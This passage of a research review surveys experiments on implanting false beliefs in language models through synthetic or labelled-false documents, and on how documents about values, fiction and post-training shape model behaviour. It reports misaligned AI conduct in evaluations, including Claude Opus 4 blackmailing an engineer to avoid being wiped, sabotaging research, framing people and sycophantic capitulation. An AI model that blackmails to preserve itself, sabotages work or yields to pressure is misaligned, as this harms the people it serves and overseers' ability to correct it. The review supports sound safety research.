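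This weakens the argument from the Floo Network. If training can make a model less likely to mention a claim that it still treats as true, then a claim's absence from the model's answers doesn't show that the model treats it as fiction.

### Whether it matters who makes the claim

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to believe claims from well-known sources. They rewrote a set of documents in three versions, one attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, one attributing them to believable invented ones, and one with every affiliation removed. Belief was about the same in all three, whereas human readers usually give more credit to a named professor than to an anonymous post. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so its effect is hard to interpret.

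An earlier experiment had suggested that a statement's source should affect whether a model treats it as true. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases and finetuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on statements such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is one of two random tags that stand for sources. The data also included questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". The answers fitted the named person if the first tag had introduced the alias, but never if the second tag had.

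The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, using the same two tags but no questions. When they asked about these aliases, the model more often answered as if a statement were true when the statement had carried the tag that had been reliable. The tags had no meaning apart from their record of reliability, so the model must have learned from that record how much to rely on each one.

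A tag's good record could even outweigh the evidence about which statements were true. In one version, the reliable tag marked true statements, and the unreliable tag false ones, 95 per cent of the time. The model relied more on the reliable tag's few false statements than on the unreliable tag's few true ones, although the training questions showed which statements were true.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect small. On one test, the model relied more on text with a completely new tag than on text with the tag that had a good record, which they could not explain. The effect grew with model size but shrank as the number of examples per update (the batch size) increased. It may therefore be weaker in production runs, which use very large batches, although larger batches also lowered the small model's scores overall.

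The two results don't necessarily conflict. The random tags distinguished statements that would help the model predict other text from statements that wouldn't. In the documents about cakes and concrete, every source agreed, so distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones would not have helped the model predict anything. Training on 40,000 documents that agreed may also have left little room for a famous name to strengthen the effect. A fairer test would have credible and dubious sources contradict each other in the same training run, with too few documents on either side for volume alone to determine the result.

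Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any claim that appears inside a special tag in its prompt. Each training document followed a tag containing a claim and was written as though that claim were true. The researchers then tested the tag with claims that were not in the model's training data, and counted the answers that acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from.

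For an 8-billion-weight model, the share of such answers to simple questions rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims, and 86 per cent after 10,000. Each new claim may have strengthened the tag's track record, but each also came with 100 documents, so more claims meant more training. When challenged, the model abandoned its answers more easily than one finetuned on the claim itself. A 27-billion-weight model nearly always answered in line with the tag but usually cited it as the source, which looks more like following an instruction than believing the claim.

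### Text that is labelled false

Clearly labeling a text as false may not stop a model from believing it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. They also tested a longer notice that listed which parts were untrue. Both notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. A notice calling each text a "fake document from Makebelievistan" also had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible claims.

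The model could understand the labels. When the researchers showed it one of these documents and asked whether the document was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that it was not. It probably learned the claim anyway because the loss also counts the tokens that state the falsehood. When someone later asks about Roman concrete, the question doesn't include the warning.

A label at the start mostly failed to protect these models, which counts against Gwern's advice to put labels before examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a hint of the same weakness when they used the words "is" and "is not" in place of random tags. The model learned the "is" statements better when tested on a person's name, but not when tested on details such as the person's country.

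Some framings may work better than a bare denial. In informal finetuning experiments, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, found that the sentence "The document below is false" had little effect on whether models believed a document. Belief fell significantly when the introduction attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert deny it. The suggested reason is that such framings resemble text already in the models' training data. These are one person's early results, but they are the part of this evidence closest to Gwern's argument, because they suggest that a recognisable sign of fiction can reduce belief more than the word "false" does.

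Slocum and colleagues found one way to block belief completely. They trained the model on conversations, each preceded by an instruction that set out the false claims, called them false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The pretending probably mattered, because the longer warning notice had also summarised the false account and did not prevent belief. This counts against the simpler explanation that the model could predict the conversations without storing anything new because the instruction already contained the claims. When used with documents, the same instruction only partly blocked belief.

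Teaching a model to keep a claim within its frame can also require training examples from outside that frame. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a model only on tagged documents, it often gave false answers to prompts without a tag. To teach the model when to leave the claims out, they added ordinary instructions, some with no tag and some with an irrelevant tag, paired with the original model's answers.

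### How far the argument about fiction holds

A real corpus gives a model plenty of that practice with Harry Potter. Encyclopedias, reviews and film news all describe the stories as fiction, and an enormous amount of text about getting to work recommends trains and buses. The Floo Network would also count as an egregious claim in Slocum and colleagues' scheme, the kind for which even a plain warning helped. Gwern is very likely right about the Floo Network, but it is the easiest case for his argument.

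The thriller's claim about seaweed has none of these advantages. It is plausible, few other texts contradict it, and nobody has written an article explaining that the author made it up. The novel contains signs of fiction, such as invented characters and dialogue, but most training sequences taken from it won't include the title page, and a page on which a doctor treats a sting may read much like a memoir.

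The model may still not believe the claim, because it appears only once, in one novel. Getting a model to believe the false claims about cakes and concrete took thousands of documents. A textbook that mentioned the seaweed once would probably have no visible effect either. Gwern observed that models don't repeat what they read in novels, which could be partly because most novels' claims rarely appear anywhere else.

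None of these experiments put the same plausible claim into fiction and nonfiction and compared the results. Researchers could train one model on 10,000 short stories containing the seaweed claim and another on 10,000 health articles containing it, using the same number of tokens. If Gwern is right, only the second model will recommend the seaweed to a swimmer. The stories would need several styles and settings, since a model might otherwise associate the claim with one recognisable format.

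Training can also damage a model's ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real or fictional, then compared the probabilities for the two groups. Some of the fictional names were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were new, such as the Ondari River. The model they had trained with tags still separated real from fictional well. Models finetuned in the usual way, on thousands of documents that presented one false claim as fact, lost much of their ability to tell real things from newly invented ones.

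All of this concerns statements of fact. Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test beliefs about values, and the thesis of *Unwitnessed Promises* is a belief about values. No measurement or count contradicts it, and capable people argue both sides in the corpus. A story also doesn't have to be believed to teach something about values. Readers can learn from a novel how a decent person treats a promise while knowing that the person never existed, and Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs depend on models being able to do the same.

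## Whether documents about values change how a model acts

Researchers mostly study values by training a model on documents about good and bad behaviour, then testing what it chooses or does. Nearly all of these documents are about AI systems, and language models wrote most of them for the experiments. Training on them has changed models' choices, sometimes by a lot, but the documents have little in common with an ordinary book.

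### Good and bad examples in pretraining

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion. One model trained on that text alone. For a second model, the researchers filtered out documents about AI, which made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining corpus. Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total. One got documents about AI systems behaving well, and the other got documents about them behaving badly.

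The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model itself. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning that it goes against what the developers intend. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

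The researchers built the training documents from the article questions. For each question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation took the good action, and about as many in which it took the bad one. The documents, which included news reports, lecture transcripts and science fiction, also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extended to new situations.

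The table gives the share of misaligned choices. In the rows marked "midtraining only" and "at the very end", the model trained on 500 million tokens of the documents instead of 5.5 billion.

| Training documents | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training | Textbook questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
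| Web text without AI | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad examples at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good examples, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Good examples at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Before post-training, good examples throughout cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 45 to 9 per cent, and they worked about as well on the textbook questions. Bad examples throughout raised the rate on the article questions to 51 per cent but had no effect on the textbook questions.

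The rise to 51 per cent is weak evidence of harm, since guessing at random would give 50 per cent. Always picking the first option would give the same result, because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders. The model trained only on web text had the strongest bias towards one position, so its 45 per cent may partly reflect a failure to respond to the content of the questions. Guessing cannot explain the 67 and 74 per cent when the bad examples came late.

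Filtering reduced misaligned choices to 31 per cent, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes such choices more common. But the filter also removed harmless documents, such as a news report about a public meeting on military ethics, so the removal of stories about hostile machines may not explain the whole improvement.

### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then finetuned every model on the same 2.15 million conversations and more than a quarter of a million comparisons between better and worse answers. The model with good examples throughout still made far fewer misaligned choices than the one trained only on web text, at 13 per cent against 35, though its own rate had risen from 9 per cent. The researchers think it rose because the safety examples in post-training mostly taught models to refuse dangerous requests and had little to do with deception or seeking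 power.

After post-training, the model trained with bad examples throughout had a lower rate of bad behaviour than the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. When the bad examples came only in midtraining or at the very end, the damage persisted after post-training.

In tests after post-training with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), good examples in midtraining alone gave about half the benefit of good examples throughout. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, they gave about four-fifths of the benefit.

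None of the documents protected a model from harmful finetuning. When the researchers finetuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, every model began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### The limits of two-choice questions

Tice and colleagues tested their questions on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It made the misaligned choice less than 1 per cent of the time under ordinary instructions, and 99 per cent of the time when they told it to choose as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions have a clear good answer, but also means a model can score well just by recognising which answer developers want.

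A test of this kind might ask a model whether it would open all 200 invoices or only the first 20. Almost any assistant will pick the right option, so its answer is little evidence of what it will do by the hundredth invoice. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this problem and explain that models of this size cannot carry out long tasks with tools.

The textbook questions were also closer to the training documents than they might seem. The same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks. On a separate personality test, the documents made almost no difference to traits such as openness or agreeableness, so their effect may be fairly narrow. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so the smaller differences in the table are somewhat uncertain.

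### Documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic's researchers tested how models act. In their best-known scenario, a model reads company emails showing that a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair, which the model could threaten to expose. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in up to 96 per cent of trials.

To test the effect of documents alone, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on them and then on a small set of ordinary conversations, so that it could respond as an assistant. They trained a comparison model only on the conversations. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The documents were unrelated to the blackmail scenario, and the base models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published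 the scenario, so it could not have been in their pretraining data.

Claude wrote the documents in the style of blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other online material. Its instructions allowed some documents to criticise the constitution, but none could show Claude acting against it. The researchers also tried turning documents into conversations in which the assistant gives the same information when a user asks about its values. Models trained on the conversations recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more about it. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while the conversations may teach it that the assistant makes things up when users ask about this subject.

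No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, but this doesn't show that the documents alone prevented it. Anthropic also changed the conversations and the reinforcement learning, and it trained two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios much like the test.

### Memorising the constitution or acting on it

A model might be able to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this by asking a range of experimental models factual questions about the constitution and open-ended questions about their values, and by putting them in the blackmail scenario. Models that knew the constitution better also tended to give better open-ended answers and to blackmail less. The researchers conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing" the content.

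This rules out the simplest worry, that training improves recall of the constitution without changing conduct. But it doesn't show that knowing the constitution caused the better conduct, because the models had trained on different amounts of text. The extra documents could have improved recall through some passages and conduct through others.

The researchers also found that the same model gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained when they added conversations that modelled good answers, and they found it even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. They take it as a sign that the model has not fully taken on the character that the documents describe. With *Unwitnessed Promises*, the corresponding failure would be a model that accurately explains the philosopher's view of promises but gives a different view as its own.

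The name a prompt gives a model can affect its behavior in a similar way. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. It behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when the prompt called it Claude, though it behaved badly as Claude too. Kutasov and colleagues think that an unfamiliar name weakens the model's link to the character that safety training shaped.

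To test whether the documents' effect would last, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on constitution documents. The versions that started better stayed ahead throughout. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that documents would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

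### What the stories say about fiction

Training on fiction can change how a model acts. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used only clearly fictional stories, totalling 14 million tokens, which a pretrained model wrote from a prompt that included the constitution. Training on them significantly reduced misaligned behaviour across three scenarios covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Gwern suspects that models keep what they learn from fiction separate, but this reduction would not be expected if they kept all of it separate.

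Gwern's more careful claim, that a novel mostly helps a model predict similar text, may still be right. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model reads the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI usually go. If they are right, the training stories changed how the model continues a story. They might have less effect on a task like checking 200 invoices, which is much less like the opening of a dramatic story.

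Tice and colleagues had no success with stories. They tried 881 million tokens of out-of-copyright fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful AI companion, and 346 million tokens of new stories about a virtuous being identified only by a made-up marker. Neither set worked nearly as well as the documents built from test questions. The new stories helped somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was the being with that marker. Apparently the model had learned something about the character but did not apply it to AI assistants in general.

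The content of the stories may explain why the two groups got different results. In the stories that failed, the AI was often a minor character and much of the text was plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories were about AIs that lived by the constitution. A later set of about 12,000 stories also described the characters' thoughts as they set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism, and adding these to the other documents cut misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect. Anthropic's models were also more capable, and a test of actions may detect effects that two-choice questions miss.

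### Short reactions in the first person

A much smaller amount of text can change how a model acts when the model learns it as its own speech. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) finetuned ten models on brief replies to everyday events such as a late bus. They based the design on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts to almost everything. They trained each version of a model on 343 replies written from one belief, such as that one is incapable, or from its opposite. The replies hardly ever named the belief. At 30 tokens each, they would come to about 10,000 tokens, less than a tenth of a book.

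The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each situation. It included topics the training had not covered, such as what a person remembers or how they explain a setback. The models chose the reply that fitted their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before.

Their behaviour on other tasks changed too. In all five sets of models that the researchers tested this way, the "incapable" versions were more likely than the "capable" ones to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. The two versions had about the same knowledge, since they got about the same number right when the researchers removed that option. On questions that both could answer, the incapable version chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable one. It was also more likely to give up after being told an answer was wrong.

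Wu and colleagues predicted the effect on "I don't know" before they tested for it, so the finding is less likely to be luck. But training on the belief of being unlovable had no clear effect on behaviour, and one other result went against their theory's prediction. The main comparison is between versions trained on opposite beliefs, so it doesn't show how far each one moved from the original model.

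The size of the effect depended on how the researchers presented the sentences. In one 8-billion-weight model, training on them as the model's own replies moved its questionnaire answers by 22 points. Presenting them as the thoughts of someone called Sam moved the answers by 16.5 points, and presenting them as examples on a therapy worksheet moved them by 11. Those two versions still had at least half the effect of the first. A book is closer to them, since an assistant trained on it is learning someone else's words.

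Replacing some of the replies with ones written from another belief weakened the effect more than replacing them with neutral ones. This suggests that if models are trained on great works that contradict one another, as the plan proposes, the works could partly cancel out. However, opposing reactions to a late bus are very different from opposing moral philosophies, so the result may not carry over.

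### Wording that takes a position

Writers usually can't control how a model is trained on their text, but they can choose its wording. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested ten features of writing about animal welfare. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of short passages meant to differ only in that feature. For example, one passage says there is a "moral duty" to free an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, and the other says there is a "protocol". They finetuned separate copies of a model on each side of the pairs. Then they gave each copy 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer favoured the animals, and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. They compared the probabilities each copy assigned to the two answers.

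In a 1-billion-weight Llama model, seven features strengthened the preference for the answer that favoured animals. They included moral vocabulary, emotion words, confident claims and telling events as a story. Hedged language and concrete sensory detail weakened the preference. Changing "the crew member" to "I" made no difference. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that their effect depended on the model producing the replies as its own, not on grammar. In a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, nine of the ten effects were in the same direction, but several were much weaker and only six were statistically significant.

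Brazilek and Dunn advise people who write about animals to state a position instead of describing a scene. The evidence for this advice is weaker than the number of significant results suggests, though the advice may still be sound. Both models already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions before any finetuning. In the Llama model, most of the finetuning weakened that preference, and only moral vocabulary, evaluative claims or severe depictions of harm strengthened it. The other features that seemed to help mostly just made the preference weaken less.

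Another difficulty is that the answers differed in style. Brazilek and Dunn note that the pro-animal answers used slightly more direct statements and the others more concessions, so a model trained on confident sentences might favor the pro-animal answers for their form alone. This explanation is more plausible because some of the passages take no moral position. One "certain" passage says only that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is in the shaft. Style is a weaker explanation for the effect of moral vocabulary, which was significant in both models.

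*Unwitnessed Promises* would probably read like most academic philosophy, with the thesis hedged in some places and objections stated at full strength in others. Based on these results, a polemical version might have a larger effect on a model, but 100 passages of about 140 characters on a single subject are a poor stand-in for a book-length argument.

### Showing, describing and giving reasons

Most moral philosophy argues for a principle but shows fairly little of anyone following it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when documents describe a rule without showing it in action. They invented a job in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run. A charter of seven rules often favours a ship other than the cheapest. They midtrained models on 190 million tokens about the charter, then finetuned them on examples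 that needed only five of the rules.

A model with about 110 billion weights followed the charter on the two remaining rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had not been trained on documents about it. For a 27-billion-weight model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The documents included many examples of models following those two rules. When the researchers replaced these examples with the same amount of description, the benefit shrank in both models.

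Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also found that examples of good behaviour were not enough. They finetuned a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant turned down a chance to do something like sabotage a rival, but this lowered the model's rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training conversations also reasoned about its values before declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They got a similar improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice.

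The conversations about dilemmas are the closest thing in this research to a book on ethics, because a human has the problem and most of the text is reasoning. Training on them improved how the model behaved when it faced a dilemma itself. Unlike a book, though, they consisted of an assistant's answers in an assistant's format, and Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution. Without that rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent.

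### Doses measured in books

The quantities of text are easier to picture in lengths of a 130,000-token book.

| Text | Tokens | Length in books | When the model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples throughout, Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion | 42,000 | Pretraining and midtraining |
| Good examples late, Tice and colleagues | 500 million | 3,800 | Midtraining, or a short run after it |
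| Rewritten fiction, Tice and colleagues | 881 million | 6,800 | Midtraining |
| Constitution documents and some stories, Kutasov and colleagues | Over 300 million | Over 2,300 | Between pretraining and conversations |
| Charter documents, Baines and colleagues | 190 million | 1,500 | Midtraining |
| Stories only, Kutasov and colleagues | 14 million | 108 | Between pretraining and conversations |

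The set of more than 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 to 25 per cent, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. But the amount of text alone doesn't reliably predict its effect, since 108 books' worth of stories had a clear effect in one experiment while 6,800 books' worth of rewritten fiction did little in another.

The number of tokens is an especially poor guide to their effect across stages of training. Tice and colleagues used the same 500 million tokens of good examples in midtraining, where they were 1 per cent of the text, and in a short run afterwards, where they were half of it. The short run had only about 240 updates, but it raised the learning rate again after midtraining had brought it down to zero, so each update could change the weights more. After post-training, the model that saw the examples in the short run made misaligned choices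 15 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the model that saw them in midtraining.

Models also have less training in which to forget text that comes late. In the Hubble experiments, models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training. But adding text late doesn't always work best. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding first-person reflections on values to about 10 per cent of pretraining documents. Adding such reflections only in midtraining made models follow the intended principles less well and did not improve their answers to dilemmas about AI risk. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, the best results after post-training also came from including examples throughout training, but that model had trained on eleven times as many of them, so the advantage could come from timing, quantity or both.

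Finetuning on examples of the task itself can affect how a model acts far more than documents do. In the trading game, 164 examples that favoured profit, less text than a single book, outweighed 190 million tokens about the charter.

In a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens, one pass over the 300 great works would make up 0.04 per cent of the text. It would take about 26 passes to reach the 1 per cent that Tice and colleagues used. In a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens, 1 per cent would be more than a million books. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a larger run needs the same share or only the same quantity.

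### Texts written to change a model

None of these experiments trained a model on an existing book about values and then tested its behavior. The documents with the largest effects had advantages that a book lacks. They were about AI systems, the good examples were consistent with each other, and Tice and colleagues used thousands of them for each of the article questions.

*Unwitnessed Promises* is about promises people make. A model could learn from it that a promise to a dead donor still binds a museum's trustees, but treat this as a view about museums or as one philosopher's opinion. To apply the principle to the invoices, the model would have to extend it from human promises to its own agreement with a user. The results with advice on users' dilemmas and with Sam's thoughts suggest that models can do some of this, but in both cases the researchers wrote the text to express a single outlook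 throughout.

A developer who wanted a model to act on the book's thesis when handling the invoices could instead follow Anthropic's method. A language model would write thousands of documents in which AI systems finish dull work that nobody will check and explain why in the philosopher's terms. If a model trained on those documents then opened all 200 invoices, the philosopher's idea would have changed its behavior, even if the book had never been in its training data.

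## How much of this influence post-training overrides

Even after a set of documents has shaped how a model acts, its developer still has to train it to be an assistant. Alexander expects this post-training to determine the model's views regardless of what was in its pretraining corpus. Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what pretraining made likely wherever its safety training gives no guidance.

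Two hypotheses differ on how much post-training overrides the influence of pretraining. Under the fresh-start hypothesis, a model's outlook depends almost entirely on its post-training data. Two models with different pretraining would end up alike after the same post-training, even on questions that post-training didn't cover. Under the selection hypothesis, pretraining gives a model many possible ways of responding, and post-training makes some of them more likely. The two models would then agree on whatever post-training covered but could still differ on everything else.

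Under both hypotheses, post-training can change a model a great deal, so a large change doesn't show which is right. The more useful evidence is how models behave on questions that post-training leaves open.

### When the examples leave the motive open

Baines and colleagues created such a case with their trading game. They midtrained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both models on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same choice. On new cases where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The selection hypothesis predicts this result, since the examples fitted either motive and the earlier documents determined which one each model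 acted on.

The result changed when 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, favoured the opposite motive. The first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as it had without the conflicting examples, so a tester who only asked about its values would have missed the change in its behaviour.

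The effect also depended on the method of post-training. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after post-training on example answers, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then made the profitable choice anyway. Baines and colleagues also cite a March 2026 finding by OpenAI researchers that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training.

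Finetuning can also weaken behavior a model learned earlier if the finetuning examples leave that behavior out. Baines and colleagues midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, then finetuned them on code that used only four. The models then used the other four rules less. Examples that never use a rule may teach a model not to use it.

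In these experiments, post-training overrode the influence of a fairly small set of invented documents. Associations a model already has may be harder to displace. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that synthetic documents could predictably steer later learning when they added a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an existing one. That may be why its documents about cheating failed, even though they led the models to describe cheating favourably.

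### Reward models that keep their base model's preferences

Many forms of reinforcement learning use a reward model, which scores answers to prompts. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked the better one. If the reward model retains preferences from its own pretraining, those preferences can influence the assistant through post-training.

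*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such preferences in ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This gives a complete ranking, so the result doesn't depend on which answers the researchers thought to try. One developer had trained a Gemma version and a Llama version on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama version gave them to variants of "Freedom".

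To test whether this difference was systematic, the researchers used psychologists' lists of words about agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "friends" and "family"). Across 27 positive wordings of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, using 27 other wordings, so it is unlikely that each model family simply scores certain words highly whatever the question.

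The same difference appeared in the language models underneath, both before and after their developers' post-training. The researchers compared the models' probabilities for each one-word answer with this formula:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here *p* is the probability Gemma gives a word and *q* is the probability Llama gives it. A high score means Llama gives the word a much higher probability than Gemma does, and the first factor prevents words that both models are very unlikely to say from dominating. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of the assistant versions, and the gap generally grew with model size.

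Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma assistants, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of it, but did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, and those built on either of the others. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group used a training method designed to preserve part of the original language model, which may be why.

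This is good evidence against the strongest form of the fresh-start hypothesis, because identical preference training left the models with different preferences. But Llama and Gemma differ in many ways besides their pretraining text, and nobody has traced the preference for "Freedom" to particular documents. A preference between single words may also have little effect on how an assistant handles a real request.

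Other work finds a similar pattern in errors of judgment. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, finetuned two base models, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's. They tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same finetuning data. On a measure of how well models fit into groups, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and by instructions 0.03. However, 0.10 is still a weak grouping, and the models had no preference training, which might have changed them further.

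### Tracing sycophancy through training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way to a user's opinion or objection, even without new evidence. It is a useful test because people usually blame post-training for it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked it across 741 saved copies of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release.

In each trial, the model reads a short account of something a person did, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict for it, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every copy starts from the same position. The simulated user then expresses the opposite opinion, and the researchers measure the probability that the model abandons the original verdict in its next answer. They subtract the probability that it does so after a neutral remark,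 because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure.

Most models were already sycophantic before post-training, on average across 240 moral questions. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra chance of abandoning a verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 updates, when the developers introduced text containing instructions during midtraining. In the Swiss model Apertus, the figure changed little until supervised finetuning, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 models, the median size of the change between the base model and the release was 11 points, with increases in some models and decreases in others.

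The average conceals which questions a model gives way on. To measure how much of that pattern comes from an earlier stage, Huang and Cai try to predict the released model's response to pressure on each question. One prediction uses only the earlier copy's answers without pressure. Another also uses how much pressure moved the earlier copy on that question. They fit both predictions on four-fifths of the questions, test them on the rest, and calculate:

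I = 1 − (squared error with the pressure data / squared error without it)

If the pressure data reduce the error from 100 to 97, *I* is 0.03. If they reduce it to 10, *I* is 0.9. These are the results for moral questions when the user states an opinion:

| Source of the prediction | *I* |
|---|---|
| Base model, 29 models | Median 0.03, highest 0.31 |
| After supervised finetuning, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
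| After preference training, several models | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| Best model with the same base but different post-training, six releases | 0.44 at most |

So we can tell very little from the base model's response to pressure about which questions the released model will give way on. The high figure after preference training is partly to be expected, because little training may remain before release. The comparison between models with the same base is stronger evidence. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant both came from the same 8-billion-weight Llama base, but in the peanut case the user's opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 per cent in Hermes 3 and only from 49 to 60 per cent in Meta's assistant.

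The measure leaves out anything that the base model's answers without pressure already predict, so a median of 0.03 does not mean that pretraining contributed only 3 per cent of the final behaviour. The base model's internal state also contained some further information about the final pattern, which reduced the remaining error by 7 to 18 per cent of the original error in the models the researchers examined.

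The most informative exceptions are five versions of OLMo 3 7B that were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised finetuning. On a version of the measure that combines 13 kinds of pressure, the base model scored 0.94 for the version trained on mathematics and 0.91 for the one trained on code, but only 0.33 for the one trained to follow instructions. Solving equations gives a model no practice in responding to a user's opinion, so the base model's pattern remained, while following instructions is much closer to the behaviour being tested.

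### Questions that post-training covers

Post-training has a more direct effect on political opinions, since examples of an assistant discussing politics show the model which stance to take. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 550 questions about 11 contested topics at different points in post-training. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training run. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised its support for immigration by 15 points and left neutrality almost unchanged.

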